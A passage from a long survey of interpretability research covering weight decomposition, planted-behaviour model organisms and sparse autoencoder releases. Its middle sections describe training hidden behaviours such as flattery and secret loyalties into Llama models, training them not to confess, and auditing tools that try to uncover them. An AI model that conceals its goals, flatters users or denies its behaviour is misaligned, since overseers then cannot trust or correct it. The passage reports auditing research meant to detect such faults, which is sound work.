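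Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split all 24 weight matrices other than the vocabulary matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which are active. In the attention layers, pieces with a recognisable function typically span several heads. If that is also true of GPT-2 small, heads are an awkward unit for describing a circuit, and some of the differences in head counts between sibling models may come from using heads as the unit. As a demonstration, they edited a few pieces by hand and changed how the model predicts emotions.

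They trained this model on the Pile, the collection EleutherAI used for Pythia, and not on children's stories. The model is small mainly to limit computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, say that scaling the approach to large models takes vast amounts of computing. They look only for the pieces that handle chosen inputs and leave everything else to one catch-all component. This let them extract the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the code that styles web pages, with about 7% of the computation the full decomposition had needed.

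Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, demonstrated a related method on a larger model, a Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, and used it to recover mechanisms behind the name-completion circuit. Researchers do not yet have complete accounts even of models designed to be legible. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied transformers with most weights set to zero. For 12% to 31% of weights, they found one short description that could predict when removing the weight would change the model's output.

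### What story models leave out

TinyStories models learn few facts. When prompted for the language people speak in France, the 28-million-parameter model answered "English" and a one-layer model answered "Spanish", although a smaller model answered correctly. Eldan and Li left out most knowledge on purpose, so researchers can't use these models to study how a model recalls a capital city, writes code or switches between languages.

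It is also hard to tell how original the models' stories are. The models do not copy passages, and most of the five-word strings they write never occur in the training stories. But Eldan and Li could not rule out that a model reuses the outline of a training story and changes the details. In that case, a circuit found in the model would explain how it fills in an outline, which may have little to do with how a larger model plans a text. Researchers can also disagree about simple models, as they have about what much smaller networks learn when trained only on group multiplication.

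For safety research, the most serious limitation of story models is that they do not show faults such as concealing opinions or flattering users. Larger models do, but researchers rarely know in advance what a model's faults are, so they cannot tell whether a method has found them all.

### Planting a fault and looking for it

Safety researchers therefore take a capable model and train a fault into it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 of these planted-behaviour models so that others could test methods on the same set. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty.

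Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours by training some models on conversations that display it and others on 40,000 documents describing an invented model, PRISM-4, that behaves that way. During testing, a prompt tells each model in the second group that it is PRISM-4. Many of the models readily confessed to their behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them not to, using either examples of good answers alone or a stronger method that penalised confessions as well. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

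A second language model acted as the investigator and had ten guesses at each hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many passages for the model under investigation to continue.

Results differed greatly between training methods, which the average doesn't show. With the same tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of its runs on document-trained models. On conversation-trained models the gain was modest, and it largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. Tools that examine internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training, but made almost no difference on conversation-trained ones. A team that had built only document-trained models might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

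### Traces in unrelated text

Some planted behaviours are easy to find because the training leaves a mark on everything the model does. Minder, Dumas and colleagues demonstrated this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through a model before and after someone had planted a behaviour, and compared the activity halfway through the layers:

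δ = average activity after − average activity before.

They calculated δ separately for each of the first five tokens, looked at which words it favoured, and added it to the model's activity while the model was writing. For a model with a planted fondness for cats, the favoured words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With δ added, the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and its reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

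Minder and colleagues tested 33 planted-behaviour models built on seven base models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. An AI investigator that had this information and could send five prompts identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the planted-behaviour models. The best investigator without this information could send 50 prompts and identified the aim for 39%.

They suspect overfitting. Every training example concerns the same topic, so a model can predict the examples slightly better if it represents that topic all the time. To test this, they reset the activity along δ to its original value. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the planted material, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Training a model to chat, which covers many topics, left few traces or none. A method that relies on these traces could therefore do well on planted faults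 but miss a fault that arose in ordinary training. In the August 2025 post *narrow finetuning is different*, Alex Cloud and Stewy Slocum had raised the related concern that narrow training gives no feedback on most of a model's behaviour, which can therefore become strange.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data seemed to help. Adding one unrelated passage for every ten planted ones reduced the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the investigator did poorly in every setting. But the planted beliefs also became weaker, most of all in a small Llama model. A weaker behaviour is harder to find whatever training method produced it, so a fair comparison of methods has to hold the behaviour's strength constant.

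### Seven ways to plant the same habit

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, published in July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless habits in models: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a military subject came up. For each habit, they adjusted the training until the different versions showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points. They made 61 models this way from two base models with about 1 billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3.

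Six of their seven methods add a separate round of training to a finished model. The model learns from conversations, documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make one more likely relative to the other. Each of these three has one version with an equal amount of unrelated data and one without. The seventh method builds the habit into OLMo's original preference data and reruns that stage of training. This is closer to how a fault might arise by accident, but it needs open training data, which Ai2 had released for OLMo 2.

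They also trained 96 "students". Each one starts as a clean model from one family and learns the habit from conversations written by a model that already has it and belongs to the other family.

One of the four tools they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Its success varied greatly with the training:

| How the model got the habit | Habit identified with the oracle |
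|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, within OLMo's preference data | 10.8% |
| Student of a conversation-trained model | 28.9% |
| Student of a document-trained model | 21.7% |
| Student of a DPO-trained model | 5.6% |

Student models were about two and a half times harder to read than directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that text written to plant a habit has an unnatural style, which leaves a mark on the model separate from the habit itself. A student learns from a teacher's ordinary way of answering, so it may not pick up that mark.

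The methods had no consistent ranking from easiest to hardest. The order changed with the habit and the tool, and sometimes with the base model. The source of the training data also mattered. Submarine models trained on newly generated examples were harder to read than those trained on existing ones. These differences probably weren't due to chance, since retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed little. But this was a weak test, because the cake beliefs were hard to find in any case.

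The results on mixing in unrelated data differ from the earlier ones. In eight comparisons using the oracle on OLMo models, mixing made the habit clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two and about the same in four. The choice of tools may explain part of the difference. Minder and colleagues had relied on steering and on the words that δ favoured. When Szablewski and colleagues used the logit lens, which also turns activity into words, mixing tended to make habits somewhat harder to find. They had too little usable data to tell whether the same was true of steering.

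### Checking the model before the method

A planted-behaviour model can also be a poor test because the training has damaged it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that such a model should show its behaviour reliably, remain as capable as the original and give natural outputs. They looked at what 11 earlier studies had measured:

| What to check | How Wang, Bau and Wallace measure it | Earlier studies that reported it |
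|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | How often it appears when triggered | 11 |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on a general test | 4 |
| Chat quality | Grades from a language model | None in full, 4 in part |
| Natural reasoning | Whether a judge can tell its written reasoning from the original model's | 1 in full, 1 in part |
| Natural activity | Share of words favoured by δ that give the behaviour away | 1 in full, 2 in part |

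They convert each result to a scale on which 1 means indistinguishable from the original model. For written reasoning, if the judge is right a fraction d of the time, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1. A judge who can only guess is right half the time, which gives a score of 1.

Some released models do poorly on these measures. Wang, Bau and Wallace tested 80 models from the Pando suite, each of which follows a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' reasoning scored 0.47, so the judge could pick them out about 77% of the time. Some had been trained on one-word answers and gave no reasons when asked. Interviewing such a model is nearly useless, so any tool that examines its internals seems more valuable than it would on a model that can explain its decisions.

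A planted behaviour is sometimes easier to find in a less damaged model. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Wang, Bau and Wallace built medical models that favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for the young or low doses for Asian patients. Tests revealed more of the racial bias in models with higher medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that were better at chat. Capability therefore affects the test results, but nobody yet has a simple way to correct for it.

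They recommend DPO over training on example answers, because it cost their medical models less accuracy. They also recommend moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original:

final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

One model showed the age bias as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, while the other scores had begun to recover. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to count.

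They advise against routinely mixing in chat data, contrary to Minder and colleagues' recommendation. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the written reasoning less natural. With one set of chat data, 11.1% of answers were bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Their medical models already had almost no readable traces, so mixing had little to remove. It is probably best to measure the traces first and mix only if there are some.

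### Made objects and found ones

Evolution shaped the T phages, and nobody designed them to suit a laboratory method, although researchers biased the set by choosing convenient ones. So when resistance and serum tests grouped T4 differently, the disagreement revealed something previously unknown about phages. The LessWrong post *on model organisms 1* likewise distinguishes organisms found in the wild from the knockouts that biologists make from them. Even with mutants they had made, such as Epstein and Edgar's T4 mutants, experimenters still had to find out what each broken gene did.

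Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know beforehand what a method should find, so they can count its misses as well as its successes. Phage workers often lacked this advantage, though they could do something similar by testing a counting method on a stock that others had already measured. That stock would contain the same kind of phage that the method would later have to count, whereas a planted fault may differ from a natural one in ways that make it easier to find.

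One reply is that researchers can improve how they build and report these models. Szablewski and colleagues want benchmarks to cover many behaviours and training methods, to match and report the strength of each behaviour, and to include students as difficult cases that take few resources to make. They advise against reading much into any single model's result. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, also calls for more natural models. These proposals answer part of the objection, since a method that succeeds across seven kinds of training and on students is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one training method.

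It is harder to show that any of the recipes resembles the way real faults arise. Wang, Bau and Wallace assume that a realistic model differs little from its original except in the fault, which is plausible but untested. They also warn that developers could train for high scores on the paper's checks without making the models more realistic. A direct test would need natural faults that researchers already understand, and people plant faults because these are scarce.

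Planting behaviours earlier in training might narrow the gap. Szablewski and colleagues changed only a late stage of training, and they expect behaviours from earlier stages to be harder to find. Pythia could be used to check this on a small scale. Anyone with its checkpoints and data could plant a fault by rerunning the end of pretraining, as its makers did with the pronouns.

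## Released sets of sparse autoencoders

People who plant a fault in a model often release the model so that others can try their tools on it. Several groups have also released tools, especially sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

A released SAE differs from the other shared objects because it is an instrument already fitted to a single model. A phage laboratory could use the same agar for T2 and T7, but an SAE works properly only on vectors from the layer and model it was trained on. Feature 6159 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 6159 in the SAE for the next layer. An SAE can, however, be adapted to a closely related model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google made SAEs for the chat versions of its Gemma 3 models by training the SAEs for the ordinary versions a little further. Earlier work had suggested that most features would carry over.

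### What it takes to make a set

The makers of an SAE have to choose its width, which is the number of features in the dictionary, and its sparsity, which is how many features are active at once. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the SAEs they trained for Google's earlier Gemma 2 models. Their training minimised

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features),

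where h is the model's vector and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Raising λ leaves fewer active features for a person to read through, but makes the reconstruction worse. Widening the dictionary tends to split broad features into narrower ones, so an SAE with 16,000 features and one with a million may describe the same vector in quite different terms. Nobody knows the right value for either setting. Makers who want a set to serve many purposes therefore train several versions.

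They also choose where to attach the SAE. Lieberum and colleagues used three places in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward block, and the main vector that passes from layer to layer (the residual stream). Covering every layer at two widths took 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter model and 42 × 3 × 2 = 252 for the 9-billion-parameter model. With several levels of sparsity for each, and some extra widths, the release came to more than 2,000 SAEs.

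To train an SAE, researchers have to run billions of tokens through the model and either save the resulting vectors or keep recomputing them. For one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the vectors from 8 billion tokens filled about 110 terabytes, and Lieberum and colleagues saved about 200 times that much in total. Storing vectors for up to 100 days was still usually at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them. The project used more than 20% of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

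Getting the sparsity right takes additional compute. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that models the feed-forward blocks of all layers together. With a penalty like the one above, the number of active features stalled above the target, and 41.2% of features were never active in the last 8 million or so tokens of training. Adjusting the penalty meant training again. Fixing the number of active features avoids this tuning, but some layers are harder to model than others. With ten active features in every layer, the transcoder left 5% to 12% of the variation unexplained in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. A set of SAEs with the same sparsity throughout is therefore likely to describe some layers much better than others.

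### The main releases

The early public sets were for GPT-2 small. Joseph Bloom released one, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi later used to study failures at name completion, and OpenAI released another. In 2024 OpenAI trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. But He, Shu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Llama Scope* that each covered a single layer of a model whose weights were not public. Their own set was for an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and they hoped it would give researchers a "common language".

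| Set | Models | Places in each layer | Widths | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters; three layers of the 27-billion model | Attention, feed-forward, main vector | 16,000 to 1 million | Google's own |
| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | The same three, plus transcoders | 32,000 and 128,000 | Public |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3 with 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters | The same three, plus transcoders | 16,000 to 1 million | Google's own |
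| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | Main vector only | 32,000 to 128,000 | Alibaba's own |

He, Shu and colleagues worked mainly at Fudan University, so at least some academic groups can produce a full set. They kept theirs manageable by covering one model at one level of sparsity, which took 256 SAEs (32 layers × 4 places × 2 widths). Google covered five sizes of Gemma 3, each in an ordinary and a chat version, but trained its widest dictionaries only at four depths, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team that makes the Qwen models, describes 544 SAEs in 14 groups, each covering every layer of one model.

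An openly released set can still be hard to reproduce. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the Qwen team used private training text and mostly studied the base models, although people mainly use the chat versions. It presents another set for Qwen3's chat models, made with public text.

### How researchers end up with the same files

The 2,000 files can serve as a shared reference only if teams choose the same ones. A good deal of work has used just a few of them, partly because of decisions the makers took for their own reasons. For example, Lieberum and colleagues trained the full range of widths for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model only at layer 12, so anyone who wants to compare widths in that model has to work there. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard benchmark for SAEs, used the same layer,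 and later tests of SAEs have often returned to it.

Advice and software narrow the choice of SAE further. For most people looking for features connected to a behaviour, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of 262,000 features, with 30 to 60 active at once. The free library SAELens loads an SAE by name, and the instructions on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* download page give the example "gpt2-small-res-jb", which belongs to one of the early GPT-2 small sets.

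Many people first see these features on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows the texts on which each feature is most active and a short description written by a language model. Neuronpedia's page for *gemma-3-27b* opens on the SAE with 16,000 features at layer 16. When one researcher collected descriptions for this model in 2026, the site had them for only four of its 62 layers. Someone who needs descriptions is therefore likely to study one of those four layers.

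Researchers call some of these default versions "canonical". The label makes it easy to say which file a paper used, but it isn't evidence that the file is more accurate than the other versions. The browser also opens by default on a narrower dictionary than the makers recommend, so two studies can both use Gemma Scope 2 and have no SAE in common.

### Looking at fine-tuning through a released SAE

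Google DeepMind (2025) credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucinations, on finding secrets stored in a model, and on training safer models. *Qwen-Scope* gives a simpler example. A Qwen model had answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by how active they were on the faulty answer and found one for Chinese text near the top. They replaced the model's vector h with h + αd, where d is the direction of that feature and α is negative. The model then answered in English. This is only one case, but a developer could try the same repair without retraining the model.

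Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used released SAEs to find out what changes inside a model when somebody trains it for a new task. Chopra made four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and trained each on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school mathematics problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Chopra then ran the same test examples through the model before and after training, and compared the vectors. They had hardly moved. The SAE features for the same examples had changed far more. These are the cosine similarities for the sentence-judging task, where 1 means no change in direction:

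| Layer | Model's own vectors | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Both columns can be right. Suppose every vector has a part of length 10 that is the same for all texts and, at right angles to it, a part of length 2 that depends on the text. If training turns the shorter part to a new direction at right angles to the old one, the similarity of the whole vectors is still 10² / (10² + 2²) = 0.96. An SAE can separate the parts that vary from the part that doesn't, so it may pick up a change that barely lowers the overall similarity.

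Chopra looked up the Neuronpedia descriptions of the most disturbed features and had a language model sort them into groups, such as reasoning, code and safety. Training to refuse harmful requests affected earlier layers more than the other tasks did. Every task also disturbed some features that seemed unrelated to it, which suggests that this kind of training is less precise than it appears from the raw vectors.

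The figure of 0.557 depends on the SAE as well as the model. Each feature is active only above a threshold, so a small shift in the vector can switch it off. The SAE also fits the model as it was before the extra training. The figure is good evidence that something changed in layer 22, but a poor measure of how much. Still, Chopra, an independent researcher, did not have to train any of the nine SAEs the study needed (three widths at each of three layers).

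### What SAEBench compares

When two groups release SAEs for the same model, users need some way to choose between them. The obvious test is how well the SAE reconstructs the model's vectors. Karvonen and colleagues measure this by putting the reconstruction back into the model and seeing how much worse it becomes at predicting text:

loss recovered = (loss with reconstruction − loss with zeros) / (original loss − loss with zeros).

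If the model's prediction loss is normally 2.5, rises to 10 when zeros replace the vector, and is 2.8 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces it, the SAE recovers 7.2 of the 7.5 increase in loss, or 96%. But an SAE can score well on this measure and still have features that people can't interpret.

SAEBench therefore has eight measures, covering four abilities. Besides reconstruction, it tests whether single features match known concepts, whether a language model can describe features accurately enough to predict when they will be active, and whether separate concepts have separate features. One measure tests for a fault called absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with S might be active on only 95% of such words, because more specific features are active on the rest instead. A person who checked only a few examples would miss these failures.

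Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 and Pythia-160M, and found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that a small group of features has to be useful by itself, were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary width. Google then used a version of this training for Gemma Scope 2. On several of the tasks, simpler methods that use no SAE beat every SAE.

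The benchmark needed testing too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a follow-up by one of SAEBench's makers, ran the tests five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random choices within the tests. From the spread of the scores, Chanin worked out how far apart two single scores must be before the difference means anything:

smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × standard deviation of repeated scores.

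In the basic test of whether one feature can identify a concept, the standard deviation was 0.009, so a gap under 0.035 may be noise. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 could detect a gap of 0.004.

Two of the measures had a worse problem, which was that at some settings their scores fell as the SAE trained for longer. Both delete the features most closely linked to a concept to test how well the SAE separates concepts. Taken at face value, their scores would favour an untrained SAE, and Chanin recommends dropping both. Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each. The four designs could be distinguished with confidence on only seven of 34 scores, and on several others a different design scored best with each seed. Designers who picked a recipe after running the benchmark once may have based their choice on chance differences, and users of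 the resulting SAEs can't easily find out.

### Features that depend on the seed

Paulo and Belrose measured overlaps of only 42% and 30% between SAEs trained on the same vectors. The overlap should be nearly complete if an SAE lists the features a model really uses, as many people hoped it would. They matched the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the directions that detect features and once using the directions that write them back. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

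Training SAEs from more seeds only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one SAE. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these were interpretable. One was active on "the" and similar words in legal and formal documents, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in another SAE was a vague feature for punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher with only one SAE is therefore missing some interpretable features that another run would have found. Longer training made the SAEs more alike, but wider dictionaries made them less alike, and recent SAEs have tended to be wider.

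Users of the first Gemma Scope couldn't test this with the released files. Its makers told Paulo and Belrose that they had started every SAE in the set from the same seed. Another team had matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and got encouraging results, but some of the agreement may have come from the shared seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds, but only for one combination of width and sparsity in each series that has them.

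By contrast, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its SAE training gave similar results with two seeds, across several layers and levels of sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues offer stronger evidence, based on many seeds, models and types of SAE. They found that the features that recur across seeds contribute most to reconstructing the vectors and preserving the model's predictions. Removing an unstable feature usually makes little difference, and most unstable features respond to rare details of spelling or format. As a group, the unstable features still occupy much the same region of the model's vector space from one seed to the next, but each SAE divides up that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several seeds to build SAEs that were more stable and reconstructed the vectors equally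 well.

How much this reassures a user depends on the purpose. One stable feature is enough to steer a model away from Chinese. Showing that a model has no feature for deception is harder, because the feature's absence from one dictionary may be due to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose still regard an SAE dictionary as one useful way, among many, to divide up a model's activity.

### The model's own neurons as a rival

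The case for SAEs began with the observation that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, checked how large the improvement is. A feed-forward block already has the form of an SAE. Each neuron detects a pattern in the input and, when active, adds its own fixed vector to the output. So Ye and colleagues treated the neurons as features and ran them through SAEBench against SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. These are the accuracies when a simple classifier uses a few features to recognise a concept:

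| Source of the features | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Released SAE | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| The model's own neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The other measures were similarly close. People who inspected the features by hand also found meaningful ones almost as easily among the neurons.

The untrained model in the last row scores 0.798, so most of each score has little to do with what the model learned. The SAE's lead of 0.019 on Gemma looks more substantial relative to that baseline, but it is close to the noise Chanin found in this kind of test. The neurons did better than the SAEs on absorption, with scores of almost exactly zero, but so did the untrained model, so a low absorption score can't be a sign of good features. The comparison is decent evidence that released SAEs have a small advantage on this benchmark, but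 weaker evidence that they have one in practice.

Ye and colleagues also found that most features of a transcoder had no close match among the neurons of the block it imitates. They suspected that the transcoder was inventing features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) examined the features that do match, using 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the later layers, features that copied a single neuron were a minority of the dictionary, but they were active so often that they made up about half or more of all activity. In the Gemma family, this share rose from 57.9% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 82.8% in the one with 27 billion.

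These copies are also the features that survive a change of seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders of several widths:

| Width | Recur with another seed | Copy a neuron | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, about 94% of the neuron copies recur, compared with about 9% of the other features. Most of the additional features in a wide dictionary appear in only one run. Going from 256,000 features to a million adds only 1,600 that recur. The table does not quite support Shabalin and Piotrowski's claim that only neuron copies recur, because at the largest width about half of the recurring features match no neuron. Their other evidence comes from comparing how the transcoder and the real block respond to small changes in the input. The two agreed mainly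 on the neuron copies.

They conclude that neurons are a better basis for interpretability than most researchers assume. When they kept only the most active neurons in a block and added a small trained correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than when they replaced the block with a transcoder. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that transcoders recover neurons well in a model designed to have sparse neurons.

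Transcoders still reconstruct the block's output more accurately, and they are much better at narrow concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature chosen for a phrase was most active on that phrase 75.6% of the time, while the chosen neuron almost never was. Neurons are also clear only when they are most active. At moderate activity, they respond to a wider mix of things than transcoder features do. Few features in early layers copy neurons, so the case for going back to neurons applies mainly to the second half of a model.

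### Descriptions that work best in English

Most users read a feature's description and never examine its activity in detail. In Chopra's study, a language model sorted features by description alone. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether the descriptions on Neuronpedia hold when the same content appears in another form. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word.

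Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with a rewording of each, and recorded which Gemma Scope 2 features were active at the end of each sentence in Gemma 3 27B. The overlap between two sentences is

number of features active in both / number active in either.

The average overlap in features was 0.73 between the same Serbian sentence in two alphabets and 0.63 between an English sentence and its rewording. It was 0.39 between an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, which share only their meaning, and 0.13 between unrelated sentences. So the SAEs seem to have found features for meaning that work across languages.

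The descriptions did less well. Karne picked features that were active on both the English sentence and the reworded Russian one, and whose descriptions referred to content, such as a topic. Such features should also be active on the Serbian version, but they were inactive on it up to four times as often as on a reworded English sentence, and the gap was larger in later layers. Features were also inactive on Cyrillic Serbian up to 1.35 times as often as on the same text in Latin letters. The descriptions don't include these limitations, so someone using a feature labelled "violent content" to detect threats could miss one in Serbian.

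The factor of four is probably too high. Karne chose features that were already active on the English sentence, which makes them likely to be active on a rewording of it. Karne therefore treats the size of the gap as an upper limit. The comparison between the two alphabets does not have this problem, because neither Serbian version was used to choose the features. The result was also much the same with descriptions from two different language models. The problem is partly how people read the labels, since a feature can be real and useful in the languages a model knows best without covering its concept everywhere.

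### What users inherit from the makers

Papers that use the same released SAE are easier to compare than papers that each train their own. If one team reports that a numbered feature in a named Gemma Scope file responds to apologies, another team can examine the same feature and disagree. Epstein and Edgar's collection of T4 mutants gave phage laboratories a similar shared reference. But anyone could map the DNA defect in a T4 mutant again with other methods, whereas many SAE features exist only in one file and may not reappear in a second training run from a new seed.

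Users also inherit choices they may not know about. Some tokens, usually the first in a text, give vectors far longer than the rest, and makers often leave these out so that they don't dominate training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checked 44 released SAEs, plus six from Qwen-Scope, for distortion by such values. The effect was small in two Gemma Scope SAEs from an early layer, where the error on the remaining content was about 6% higher than the overall error suggested. The makers of Qwen-Scope filtered out the long vectors but did not state the cut-off, so others can't repeat the step exactly. If a choice like this creates a false feature, every paper that uses the file may report it, and their agreement will look like replication.

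Phage researchers could catch errors of this kind because they had more than one test. For example, resistance and serum tests grouped T4 differently. Users of a released SAE can likewise check a result by looking for it in the model's neurons or in an SAE trained with a different seed. McDougall and colleagues themselves call for such checks in their list of open problems, which includes finding tasks on which to compare SAEs with simpler methods and testing how robust claims about features are.

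Such checks would be easier if SAEs took less compute to train. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method that works out the active features step by step for each vector, so that features can compete to explain it. At layer 12 of Gemma 2, it recognised concepts as well as the Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with their 8 billion. If the method works as well on other layers and models, a small laboratory could train several dictionaries of its own and keep only the findings that appear in all of them. The laboratory would still need the released set to compare its features with anyone else's.

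## Whether shared models have made results comparable and cumulative

In 2023 two teams trained small networks on the same task, using the same recipe, and published contradictory accounts. The task was multiplication in a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group, because one shuffle followed by another always equals a third. The network receives two shuffles and must predict the third.

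Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied their design, trained 128 networks on the five-card task and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. Both teams checked their accounts on repeated training runs, so a quirk of one run probably didn't cause the disagreement.

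### Matrices or card positions

Each of the network's 128 hidden neurons adds a number that depends on the first shuffle to a number that depends on the second, and is active only if the sum is positive. Active neurons raise or lower the scores of the 120 possible answers. The dispute was about what the two numbers represent.

Chughtai and colleagues started from what mathematicians call a representation. It assigns each shuffle a matrix ρ, so that multiplying two matrices has the same effect as combining two shuffles: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). They proposed that the network looks up the matrices for shuffles a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by

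score of c = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹).

Here c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the network they studied most closely, traces from two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. One representation records only whether a shuffle is odd or even, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched ρ(ab) in the larger representation made the network perform worse than random guessing. But that part accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in those neurons' activity, and the account left the multiplication step largely unexplained.

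Stander and colleagues found that many neurons follow the position of a card. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to place k, and the second moves whatever is in place m to place 5. Together they move card 1 to place 5 only if k and m are the same. A neuron can detect this by giving each of the five places a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It subtracts the number for m from the number for k, so the difference is zero exactly when card 1 ends up in place 5. A positive difference activates the neuron, which lowers the scores of all answers that put card 1 in place 5. A partner neuron with the signs reversed does the same for negative differences. Twenty-five such combinations, one for each card and place, are enough to identify any shuffle. The set of shuffles that put a given card in a given place is a coset, and other neurons used less intuitive cosets.

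They tested this account by altering the networks, and the results matched its predictions. Reversing the signs of both numbers made no difference, and reversing only one reduced accuracy to 0%. Letting neurons respond to negative sums as strongly as to positive ones reduced the already tiny error further.

Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits the coset account. For the four-by-four matrices, the trace in the formula above equals the number of cards that c and the true answer put in the same place, minus one. A network that adds up matching cards therefore gives the same pattern of scores as one that multiplies matrices, so a good fit to the scores can't distinguish the two networks.

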